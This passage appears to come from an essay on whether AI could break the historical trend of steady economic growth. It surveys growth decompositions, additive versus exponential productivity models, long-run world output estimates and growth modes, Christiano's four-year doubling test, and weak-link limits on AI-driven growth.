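Davidson explains that many economists divide world growth into population growth, growth of output per person at the frontier, and catch-up by poorer countries. A rough breakdown for 2000–2019 uses the United States as the frontier. World population grew by about 1.2 percent a year and American output per person by about 1.2 percent. That leaves 1.3 of the 3.7 percentage points of annual world growth for catch-up, though this remainder also reflects changes in how the world's people are distributed between rich and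 poor countries.

Population growth will almost certainly contribute less to economic growth from now on. It has fallen below 1 percent a year, and the United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion.

Catch-up growth could continue for decades, but it will probably come from different countries. China's output per person is now roughly a third of the American level at purchasing-power rates, so it has less left to copy than it had in 2000. India's is roughly an eighth. If India and Africa don't grow as fast as China did, catch-up will add less to world growth.

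New technology affects the frontier term most directly. If that term stays at 1.2 percent while population adds 0.5 points and catch-up adds 1.0, world growth would be 2.7 percent, one point below its average for 2000–2019.

Without AI, the most natural forecast is therefore that world growth will decline gradually. If it stayed near 3.5 percent through the 2030s and 2040s, the trend would look unchanged, but something, perhaps AI, would have to be offsetting slower population growth and slower catch-up by poorer countries.

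### How often national growth rates change

Growth in individual countries is much less stable than the American record suggests. In *Growth Accelerations*, Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik (2005) searched for turning points in 110 countries between 1957 and 1992. To count as an acceleration, growth in output per person had to average at least 3.5 percent a year for eight years and be at least two percentage points faster than before. Output also had to end above its earlier peak, which ruled out simple recoveries from a slump.

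"Growth Accelerations", by Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, found more than 80 accelerations in national growth. A typical country had about a one in four chance of starting one in any decade, and more than half of the countries had at least one. Accelerations tended to come with more investment and trade, and changes of political regime helped predict them. But most had no connection with the standard causes, and most economic reforms did not produce one. Lasting changes in national growth are common, and economists are bad at predicting them.

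They are also bad at predicting how long fast growth will last. William Easterly, Michael Kremer, Pritchett and Lawrence Summers (1993), in *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, found that the correlation between a country's growth in one decade and its growth in the next was only 0.1 to 0.3. A country that grew quickly in the 1970s was only slightly more likely than others to grow quickly in the 1980s. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Exceptionally fast growth is usually due partly to temporary causes, and when they pass, growth falls back towards the average.

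In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) criticised forecasts that China and India would keep growing rapidly. They found that episodes in which output per person grew by more than 6 percent a year lasted a median of nine years, after which growth typically fell to about 2 percent, close to the world average. Only China, Taiwan and South Korea had kept up such growth for around three decades.

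Japan shows how far growth can fall even without a disaster. On Maddison's figures, its output per person grew by 8 percent a year from 1950 to 1973 and by a little over 2 percent a year from 1973 to 1998. South Korea grew fast for longer, but its output now grows by around 2 percent a year. China was still growing by more than 7 percent a year when Pritchett and Summers wrote. Its official growth rate has since fallen to about 5 percent, from 10 percent in the 2000s. That is a large slowdown, though milder than the sudden stop they thought possible.

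World growth is steadier than national growth because accelerations in some countries offset slowdowns in others. This offsetting stops when the same shock hits every country, as in 2009 and 2020. Useful AI would reach many countries at about the same time, so steady world growth in the past is weaker evidence for the flat-trend claim than it first appears.

### Constant amounts or constant percentages

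All of these comparisons use percentages. Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, thinks that this is the wrong way to describe technological progress. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Textbooks assume that it grows by a constant percentage *g*. Philippon argues that it grows by a constant amount *b*:

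exponential: *A*(*t* + *n*) = *A*(*t*) × (1 + *g*)^*n*

additive: *A*(*t* + *n*) = *A*(*t*) + *b* × *n*

He fitted both the exponential and the additive model to American data for 1947–1983 and used them to forecast 1984–2019. The exponential forecast was far too high, while the additive one stayed close to what happened. With productivity in 1947 set at 1, it rose by about 0.0245 a year throughout, which was 2.45 percent growth at the start. By 1987 productivity had roughly doubled, so the same yearly increase was only about 1.2 percent. On this account, the slowdown that has puzzled economists since the 1970s occurred because productivity kept rising by the same amount each year from an ever higher level.

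If productivity, *A*, rises in a straight line, output per hour curves upward, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to install more capital. In the long run, output per hour rises in proportion to *A*^(1/(1−α)), where α is capital's share of income. With α at 0.3, the exponent is about 1.4, so living standards rise by a larger amount each year, although the percentage growth rate still drifts towards zero.

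Philippon ran the same test for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, updating the estimated trend each year and forecasting ten years ahead. The additive model did better in every country, and the exponential model's errors were 30 to 60 percent larger. Even Taiwan's productivity fits a straight line, although it rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017.

The size of the yearly increase in productivity occasionally changes. Philippon finds breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930, using British data for the earlier centuries and American data from 1890. He connects the 1930 break with the large-scale use of electricity and the combustion engine, which came decades after their invention. In the 1930s American productivity growth rose from about 1 percent a year to 3.3 percent.

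He puts the chance of another break at 0.5 to 1 percent a year, which implies a 10 to 18 percent chance over twenty years. Even a break as large as the one in the 1930s would leave growth far below the 18.9 percent a year needed for a four-year doubling. The blog The Roots of Progress asks why computers have not caused a break, and whether one might still be coming, since the break from electrification also arrived late.

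The main objection is that much of the evidence for additive growth comes from a decline in year-to-year volatility. *Report likelihood ratios*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares how probable the American data since 1954 are under each model. In the simplest versions, the data are about 50 times as probable under additive growth. But percentage growth has become less volatile since the 1950s, and the additive model predicts this automatically, because shocks of a constant size become smaller relative to a rising level. Once both models allow volatility to change over time, the ratio falls to 1.56 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would then be only 61 percent confident in additive growth.

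The essay also tests Britain's much longer record, with breaks at Philippon's dates in both models. The result favors the exponential version by 3,742 to 1. As the essay warns, a ratio that large is more likely to reflect a fault in the fitting than the true strength of the evidence, but it gives no support to additive growth over the centuries.

Philippon later answered part of the criticism in *Additive Growth* (2023). He simulated 5,000 histories, each 73 years long, in which growth was exponential. The additive model's forecasting advantage was as large as in the real American data in only about 2 percent of them, or 4 percent of those in which growth happened to slow. But the simulations assume constant percentage volatility, so they don't fully meet the objection.

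In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) start from a strong presumption in favour of exponential growth and update it as the data arrive. The evidence is inconclusive until about 1960, but by 2022 the additive model has almost all the probability. Their main exponential model also keeps percentage volatility constant, so it is open to the same criticism. They claim that the additive model fits better in most of the 23 countries, whereas Philippon had earlier claimed this for all of them. A later version by Jones and colleagues states the main result only for the United States and describes growth there as "conditionally additive".

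In Philippon's formula, the amount added to productivity each year after a break is proportional to the level productivity had reached by then. Growth across several breaks is therefore a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, which can also look much like an exponential curve, or one that bends upwards even faster. Additive growth is a plausible description of the decades since the 1930s, but it does not predict how much productivity will rise each year after the next break.

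The two models are hard to tell apart from annual data. Philippon's figures imply that American output per person will double between 2020 and 2060 if productivity growth is exponential and rise by 59 percent if it is additive, which is about 1.8 or 1.2 percent a year. The gap between those annual rates is smaller than the ordinary variation in growth from one year to the next.

### What a steady record can rule out

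In frontier economies, growth rates have been persistent, and departures from them have been short. Yudkowsky therefore has good reason to expect next year's growth to be similar to this year's, but much weaker reason to expect the same of every year until a transition.

If each year has the same small chance *p* of a lasting acceleration, the chance of seeing none in 150 years is (1 − *p*)^150. When *p* is 2 percent, this is about 5 percent, so 150 years of completely steady growth would be just enough to reject a 2 percent yearly chance at the usual 5 percent significance level. A 2 percent yearly chance adds up to 33 percent over two decades. And if Philippon is right about the 1930s, the record already contains one acceleration.

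The calculation also assumes that future growth will come from the same process as past growth. Since 1870, machines have taken over particular tasks and left the rest to people, whose number has not risen just because output did. If AI could do nearly all tasks, the record since 1870 would contain no test of what happens next.

A new cause of growth can make a country's past growth rates useless for forecasting. Guyana began pumping offshore oil in December 2019, and its economic output more than tripled between 2020 and 2024. Nothing in its earlier growth rates pointed to this, but forecasters expected a boom because they knew about the oil. Nobody has yet measured how much AI could raise output, but the useful evidence is still evidence about AI itself.

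Davidson gives more weight to the modern record of steady growth when forecasting the near future, because the data are more recent and more reliable. For forecasts further ahead, he relies increasingly on the much longer history of world output, in which growth rates rose many times over.

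## World output over ten thousand years

World output rose about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BC and 2019, based on figures in David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). At 3 percent a year, that rise would take only 363 years, so for nearly all of the past twelve thousand years, growth must have been a tiny fraction of what people now consider normal.

Some researchers think the growth rate jumped a few times and stayed steady for long stretches in between. If they are right, an economy can stay on trend for centuries and then leave it quickly. Others think the rate rose more or less continuously as the economy got larger, in which case each doubling should be somewhat faster than the last, as Christiano expects. Both groups use nearly the same output estimates, and the older estimates are mostly guesses.

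### Where the ancient figures come from

Nobody measured output in the ancient world. Most of this debate uses a series from J. Bradford De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (1998), which multiplies estimates of population by estimates of income per person. De Long took the population estimates from the economist Michael Kremer. For income he had Maddison's figures, which then began in 1820.

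To estimate incomes further back, De Long assumed that a relationship from later data also held in earlier times. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly world population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. This implies an income of about $340 per person a year when population barely grew, and about $117 more when it grew by 0.1 percent a year.

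His reasoning follows Thomas Malthus, who thought that population expands until it uses up any gain in food. When De Long reissued the paper through the think tank Equitable Growth (2014), he admitted that "we can make data up out of thin air" in this way. A population with plenty of land and food can double every generation, as European settlers in America did. The world's population grew by only 0.07 percent a year between 5000 BC and 1345, so most people must have been close to subsistence. Skeletons support this, since adult men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 inches today.

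The skeletons are good evidence that people were poor, but they can't show whether output rose by 20 or 80 percent in a particular millennium. De Long's ancient output series can't show this either, because he infers income from population growth, so the series adds almost no information to the population estimates.

Those estimates agree quite well, but as De Long warned, that doesn't make them correct. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) explains that successive authors copied and adjusted each other's numbers. One historical database that Roodman uses gives error ranges of plus or minus 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC.

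De Long also adjusted modern growth for new kinds of goods. He estimated that three-quarters of today's spending is on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in income since then by an extra factor of four. This adjustment raises the growth of world output in the twentieth century from 19-fold to 37-fold. Roodman leaves it out because the variety of goods also increased before 1800, and nobody knows by how much.

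Roodman also checked De Long's method against Maddison's later estimates of income for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, which De Long had not seen. Maddison has income per person falling slightly between the years 1 and 1000, then rising by a quarter by 1500. De Long's method has it rising by about a fifth in the first period and hardly changing in the second. Maddison's early figures are also rough, so the disagreement doesn't prove De Long wrong, but two respectable methods disagree even about whether income rose or fell between the years 1 and 1000.

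Roodman's own series uses Maddison's figures where they exist and assumes a subsistence income of $400 in 10,000 BC. He fills gaps by assuming that income rises and falls with population, so income per person drops slightly between 1300 and 1400. But historians think it rose in Europe after the Black Death, because the survivors had more land each.

### Growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson describes the record of world output as a few long eras, each with its own constant growth rate. He used De Long's series, with newer population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC. In his model, a faster way of growing starts out too small to affect the total, but it keeps doubling at its own pace and eventually outgrows everything else.

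Hanson first added up four exponential curves. They fitted well, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious era. It seemed to be there only because the industrial revolution was too gradual for a simple sum of hunting, farming and industry. He therefore tried combining the modes with a different formula:

*C* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* and *y* are the old and new modes, and the power *a* controls how sharply growth changes as the new mode takes over. When *a* is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. When *a* is very large, the total is whichever mode is bigger, so the growth rate switches at once. When *a* is close to zero, the change is extremely slow.

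| Mode | Doubling time, years | When it became the largest | Doublings of output it caused | Power *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum of four exponentials** | | | | |
| Hunting | 230,000 | 2,000,000 BC | 8.7 | 1 |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BC | 7.5 | 1 |
| Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 | over 6.3 | 1 |
| **Three modes with adjustable transitions** | | | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | none |
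| Farming | 909 | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 | 2020 | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

The formula implies that the growth rate takes about 6.3/*a* of the new mode's doubling times to move from 10% to 90% of the way between the old rate and the new one. That is 2.6 doublings, or about 2,400 years, for farming and 67 doublings, or about 425 years, for industry. Hanson suggests that farming was a sharp break because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while industry developed gradually because better farming released workers for factories, which made better farm tools.

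In the three-mode fit, industry overtakes the older economy only in 2020, when growth is still rising toward 11.6 percent a year. The fit implies growth of about 5.1 percent in 2000 and 5.8 percent in 2025. Actual growth has not accelerated this way so far. It averaged 3.7 percent in 2000–2019, or about 4.4 percent with De Long's allowance for new goods added back, and has not risen since.

Hanson then estimated how fast output would double in a further growth mode if the speedup resembled earlier ones. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. He took a third ratio from comparing hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size roughly every 34 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives new doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks, respectively.

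The forecast is less precise than the closeness of these answers suggests. It rests on three ratios, one of which compares an economy with a fossil record. The sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7, and yields next doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The predicted dates of the next transition vary even more. If industry had lasted as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the three-mode version would have put the transition in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting put it in 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120.

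Hanson also refitted both versions using only data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials then predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37. The three-mode version predicted 22-fold, mainly because its fitted date for the industrial transition was 2060. The 35-fold prediction is impressive, although half of the 37-fold rise comes from De Long's allowance for new goods.

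All of these figures come from Hanson's version of May 2000, and later revisions did not change the forecast much. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, Hanson still describes three modes, each a hundred times faster than the last, but now says that this "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. A later statement of the forecast, which Econlib (2004) quoted, puts the new mode within about seventy years, with a doubling time of 7 to 16 days.

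In his example of the next transition, he assumed that the new growth mode would have a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and that the transition would be as gradual as the industrial one. The new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 percent of its previous value, for example from 4.0 to 4.2 percent. The year before, the effect is less than a tenth as large. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

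So output would look ordinary until about six years before the end of the process. The main part of the change takes about three years by the formula above. If the change were as sharp as the transition to farming, it would take about six weeks, and annual statistics would give no warning. Hanson's model does not cover catastrophe, but it shows that a growth explosion can begin soon after a flat trend.

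### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

The other reading needs only one equation. Let *y* be world output, or world population, and suppose that

d*y*/d*t* = *s* × *y*^(1 + *B*)

where *s* and *B* are constants. Dividing both sides by *y* gives the growth rate, *s* × *y*^*B*. If *B* is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *B* is positive, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, which is superexponential growth.

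To solve the equation, divide by *y*^(1 + *B*) and integrate from a starting level *y*₀:

*y*(*t*) = (*y*₀^(−*B*) − *s* × *B* × *t*)^(−1/*B*)

The expression in brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*B* × *g*₀), where *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start. At that moment, *y* is infinite. This happens because each doubling takes 2^(−*B*) times as long as the one before. With *B* at 0.55 and a first doubling of 20 years, the next ones take 13.7, 9.3 and 6.4 years. Infinitely many doublings take a total of 63 years.

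In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied this equation to 2,000 years of population estimates. In their formula, population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they apparently chose as a joke. The formula gives about 200 billion people for the start of 2026, when the actual number was a little over 8 billion. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

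Kremer (1993) gave the equation an economic explanation in "Population Growth and Technological Change". When income stays at subsistence, better technology supports more people. If every person has some chance of inventing something, more people also means faster progress, so the growth rate of population rises with population. He estimated *B* at 1.22 from a million years of data up to 1960.

Kremer also had evidence that does not depend on the world totals. After the last ice age, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. By 1500, the largest of these populations had the most advanced technology, and Tasmania, the smallest, had the simplest. This fits the idea that more people produce more inventions, though with so few regions the pattern could be a coincidence of geography.

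Roodman applied the equation to output, adding a constant rate of decay and random shocks. The shocks matter because an early plague or a lucky invention affects everything that follows. In one simulated history, growth explodes before 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. Using data since 10,000 BC, he estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations that start from 2019 output, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. He posted the paper to a preprint server in May 2026, but it dates from June 2020 and its data end in 2019.

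An earlier study by AI Impacts, *Historical economic growth trends*, found a similar relationship in De Long's series. Doubling the size of the economy multiplied absolute growth by 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, which corresponds to a *B* of 0.5 to 0.75.

Roodman tested how much his result depends on the data:

| Data | *B* | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| Since 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
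| The same, with the oldest figures cut by 63 percent | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with the oldest figures multiplied by 2.7 | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Since 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Since 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population instead of output | about 0.5 | 2175 |

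Large errors in the oldest figures barely change the predicted date, but extending the data from 2000 to 2019 moves the median from 2031 to 2047. The median was 31 years away at the end of the shorter series and still 28 years away at the end of the longer one. De Long's series, which is shorter, gives a median of 2022, a year in which world output grew by about 3.6 percent.

For output to reach infinity in 2047, growth would also have to be much faster than it is. On the simple curve without shocks, the growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the number of years left until infinity. That gives nearly 9 percent for 2026, while the IMF expects 3.1 percent. If *B* is 0.55 but the curve starts from 3.1 percent growth, output reaches infinity in about 59 years instead of 21.

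Roodman doesn't think output will become infinite. He suggests the equation leaves out something that would matter in an extreme boom, such as the time it takes for inventions to spread or the supply of natural resources. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, simulated output soared and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest and could move sharply in either direction. He thinks AI is the most likely cause of an upward explosion.

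### Objections to the smooth curve

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed the sources for premodern growth, including archaeological data that growth economists had not used. He found very little support for a smooth acceleration before the industrial revolution. He also found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC apparently go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The smooth curve fits the better archaeological data slightly worse than the alternatives do. Garfinkel accepts that growth rose sharply in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a trend that began with farming.

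Garfinkel worries that the true path of output had a different shape from the estimates, which have smoothed over long periods of no growth or slowing growth. Roodman's robustness tests do not answer this worry. When he multiplies the ancient figures by 2.7, he raises the oldest most and later ones progressively less, so the whole curve tilts but stays smooth. If historians filled gaps by drawing plausible curves between a few guesses, a statistical model will find a smooth curve in their figures even if actual growth was uneven.

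In the comments on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman defended using an explicit statistical model and looking at broad patterns without the historical details. He added that Hanson's modes also ignore the details, so both sides are extrapolating curves. An explicit model does let other people measure how badly it fails, but it can't make up for information missing from the ancient figures.

The errors in Roodman's own model cluster in a way that random shocks would not explain. Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his simulations. But when he fitted the model only to the data before each observation, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came out above the 90th percentile, and every figure since 1990 came out low. Roodman agrees that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model predicts.

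Hanson had compared the two approaches and found that the best smooth curve had an average error of 10 percent, more than five times that of his modes, and predicted infinite output in 2004. But his versions with modes each have eight adjustable numbers for 54 data points, while the smooth curve has three, so they should fit better even if neither theory is right. Evidence from Britain suggests that the industrial revolution was not a clean switch either. British output grew by about 0.6 percent a year from 1476 to 1781, which is very fast for a farming society, and by about 2 percent a year from then until the early 1900s.

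Davidson thinks the feedback between people and ideas fits the long record well but broke down around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Extending the old curve to 2047 therefore assumes that something will restore the feedback, and the curve gives no reason to expect that.

Christiano also noticed the slowdown. His blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since AD 1, using De Long's figures without the allowance for new goods. The doublings took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, and the latest one was taking more than 20. He still thought that "the smart money is on acceleration eventually continuing", and that output would be doubling every few years within 20 to 80 years. He gave the example of a ten-year doubling ending in 2035 and a five-year one ending in 2040, but said he had little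 idea when the acceleration would begin.

A reader replied that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6 percent to 3.5 percent. Earlier in history, the reader argued, three doublings had always led to faster growth, so the growth rate may already have peaked. This is a strong objection to extending the curve mechanically, but it is weaker as a forecast. Growth in the 1960s owed a lot to rebuilding and catch-up, so the later slowdown overstates the change at the technological frontier.

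Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the dispute matters less than it seems. Even if Garfinkel is right that history consists of separate modes, the latest mode is far shorter and faster than the others, and another could follow. He concedes that there is no strong reason for modes to arrive on a regular schedule, so this version of the case is somewhat weaker. His argument does succeed against the claim that 3 percent growth is a permanent feature of economies. But the two readings imply different amounts of warning, because growth on a smooth curve speeds up for decades before it explodes, while a new mode might begin without that gradual acceleration.

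### The four-year test in the historical record

For a period of any length *n*, output passes Christiano's test if it completed a doubling in 4*n* years before it first began one in *n* years. On the smooth curve, output passes whenever *B* is 2 or less, because each doubling then takes at least a quarter as long as the one before. All of Roodman's estimates of *B* for output are well below 2, and so is Kremer's for population. If the smooth curve is right, the next acceleration should pass the test comfortably.

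The historical doublings since AD 1 also pass the test. The largest drop in doubling time on Christiano's list is from 600 years to 200, a factor of three. The industrial revolution never shortened the doubling time by a factor of four, and it arrived gradually enough that someone with good statistics could have anticipated it.

The two failures that AI Impacts found are much older. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no sign of a doubling in the 24,000 years before that. A later case nearly failed the test. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, following a long period of weak growth, but an earlier doubling that had ended by 1200 was fast enough to satisfy the test. AI Impacts took its figures from a Wikipedia table that relies mostly on De Long, and according to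 a note on the page, the accompanying spreadsheet was temporarily wrong.

The first of the two cases is fragile. It depends on population doubling in De Long's table, from 7 million in 4000 BC to 14 million in 3000 BC. If there were really 9 million people in 4000 BC, with the same income per person, output would already have doubled since 8000 BC and would not have doubled again by 3000 BC, so the failure would disappear. An error of 2 million people is small, since estimates for dates that remote are usually uncertain by 75 to 100 percent.

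The older case, the transition to farming, is harder to rule out as a sudden change. It would count as gradual only if output had doubled between about 34,000 and 10,000 BC, which would require a population below 2 million at the start of that period. The nearest estimate is 3.34 million in 25,000 BC, from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey that Hanson dismissed as speculation. Still, by most accounts, hunter populations grew extremely slowly and farming sped up that growth. Hanson's fit also has a sharp transition to farming and a gradual one to industry.

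The two failures should probably count as one event, because both concern the arrival of farming. That event lasted thousands of years and happened in regions with little or no contact, so the world total is a sum of many separate transitions. The change was abrupt only compared with the even slower growth before it, and nobody alive at the time could have experienced it as sudden.

World output has doubled just over 15 times since 10,000 BC, with two failures of Christiano's test, which suggests that failures are uncommon. But if only changes of growth mode count, the rate is one failure in two. Christiano's 30 percent chance that the next transition fails lies between these rates, and the record is too limited to show that he should change it much in either direction.

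Even in a transition as gradual as the industrial revolution, the first one-year doubling of output could begin before the first four-year doubling ended, if the new growth mode were fast enough. The overlap would be about eight months with Hanson's doubling time of 2.3 weeks for the new mode, his power of 0.094 and an economy that had been doubling every 15 years.

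## How a fast-growing sector changes total growth

Hanson's simplest model adds up several activities, each growing at its own steady rate. AI can be one of these activities. Suppose AI output adds to everything else, as if it came from a separate country, while the rest of the world economy grows by 3 percent a year. If AI makes up 0.1 percent of world output and triples in a year, it raises world growth by only 0.2 percentage points. At 10 percent of world output, the same tripling would add almost 20 points.

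### When AI output adds to the rest

The table shows world growth in the years before output first doubles within one year, for two rates of AI growth.

| World growth, percent | AI output triples every year | AI output grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before the doubling year | 6 | 3 |
| Three years before | 10 | 3 |
| Two years before | 23 | 4 |
| One year before | 52 | 14 |
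| Doubling year | 100 | 100 |
| Total growth over the four earlier years | 119 | 26 |
| AI's share of output as the doubling year begins | 49 | 11 |

If the sector triples each year, world output more than doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling, which passes Christiano's four-year test. If the sector grows tenfold each year, world output fails the test, and growth looks ordinary in three of those four years. World growth first reaches 4 percent about five years before the doubling year with tripling, and about two years before it with tenfold growth.

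The boundary between passing and failing lies at slightly more than threefold growth. Let *A* be AI output and *R* all other output at the moment when the first one-year doubling begins, and let *m* be the factor by which AI output grows each year. A year later the total is *mA* + 1.03*R*. Setting this equal to 2(*A* + *R*) gives

*A*/*R* = 0.97/(*m* − 2)

Four years before the doubling year began, total output was *A*/*m*⁴ + *R*/1.03⁴. Output passes the test if *A* + *R* is at least twice that amount, which holds when *m* is about 3.2 or less. At that limit, AI already makes up 44 percent of output when the doubling year begins. When AI grows faster, it can double the total from a smaller base, so there is less time for a slower doubling beforehand. If AI output only doubles each year, the total never quite doubles in a single year.

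Revenue is a poor measure of *A*, so the fact that leading AI companies have at times tripled their revenue in a year doesn't show that the boundary is close. Revenue includes money that an AI company passes on to chip makers and data centres, and some of it replaces other spending. For example, a firm that buys $1 million of AI services instead of hiring contractors has not added $1 million to world output. Revenue can also understate growth, because the amount of AI work can grow faster than the revenue from it when prices fall.

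The main question is how fast AI will grow once it is a noticeable part of the economy, and even a perfect measure of current revenue growth can't answer it. An AI sector that makes up 0.1 percent of world output would have to keep growing 3.2-fold a year for nearly six years to reach the boundary case. Most industries slow down as they get large, and if AI slowed to doubling each year, the test would be easy to pass. Yudkowsky's threshold implies that AI growth would speed up instead.

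### Weak links and cost disease

Simple addition assumes that AI output can replace anything else people want. Economists measure how easily one thing can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is infinite in the additive example. It is the percentage by which firms increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent. If σ is 0.5 and computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 5 percent more computing per worker, so computing's share of their spending falls.

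A standard formula combines the amounts *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on of different tasks into total output *Y*:

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

With two tasks and σ at 0.5, this becomes 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂. If *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ both equal 2, output is 1. Raising *Y*₁ to 1,000 raises output to 1.996, but raising it further can't take output past 2 because the second task is the weak link.

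In Kremer's "O-ring" model of economic development, the worst-performing part of a process limits the whole. According to Conversable Economist, the space shuttle Challenger accident helped inspire the model. The shuttle exploded in 1986 because cold rubber seals called O-rings leaked.

Computers seem to fit this description. Firms use far more computing power than they once did. But *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income going to computers rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Prices fell faster than use grew, as expected with σ below 1. The data come from a 2024 release, so they miss much of the recent spending on AI data centres.

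Weak links also lead to Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol's best-known example, from the 1960s, was a string quartet, which needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did in Beethoven's day. The players' wages still have to keep up with wages in industries where productivity has risen, so concerts become relatively expensive. When people keep buying such slow-improving services anyway, those services take up more of total spending and pull total growth towards their own rate. Suppose productivity grows by 10 percent a year in half the economy and by 1 percent in the other half, so that overall productivity grows by 5.5 percent. If the fast-growing half's share of spending then falls to a tenth while both growth rates stay the same, overall growth falls to 1.9 percent.

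Jones uses software to show how strong the effect can be. If a set of tasks accounts for a share *s* of output and AI makes their productivity unlimited, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software raises output once, by about 2 percent. The next column of the table applies the formula to a third of the economy, Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for all cognitive work, and the last column applies it to half.

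| σ | Gain from unlimited software (2 percent of output) | From unlimited cognitive work (a third) | From half the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

In his published essay, Jones estimates that automating half of the economy's inputs would raise output by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist. The formula gives that result when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.2. At 0.5, the same change would double output, so forecasts based on weak links depend heavily on the estimate of σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, partly because a review of many studies put the elasticity between capital and labour at about that level. Two later studies estimated 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these figures, because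 the elasticity between capital and labour also includes firms' automation of more tasks in response to prices.

The software example holds everything else fixed. It assumes that programmers don't move to other work, research doesn't speed up, and software does only the jobs it does now. The last assumption is the least plausible for AI, because much of the value of cheap software would come from using it to automate other tasks.

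### Jones and Tonetti's accounting

Jones and Tonetti drop these restrictions in a larger model. They use it first to work out how much automation contributed to past growth, and then to project future growth. Their latest full draft is from March 2026, and they warn that its numbers may change.

In the model, people or machines can do each task, and firms pick whichever is cheaper. At the moment when a firm switches, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. For the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023, the accounting is:

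productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' advantage

1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

Here productivity means total factor productivity, and growth is in percent a year. The machines' advantage is how many percentage points faster they improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline covers people's own improvement and everything else, and is close to zero. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have been lost if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving. Machines would have become better at the tasks they already did, but the weak links, the tasks that hold back total output, would have remained.

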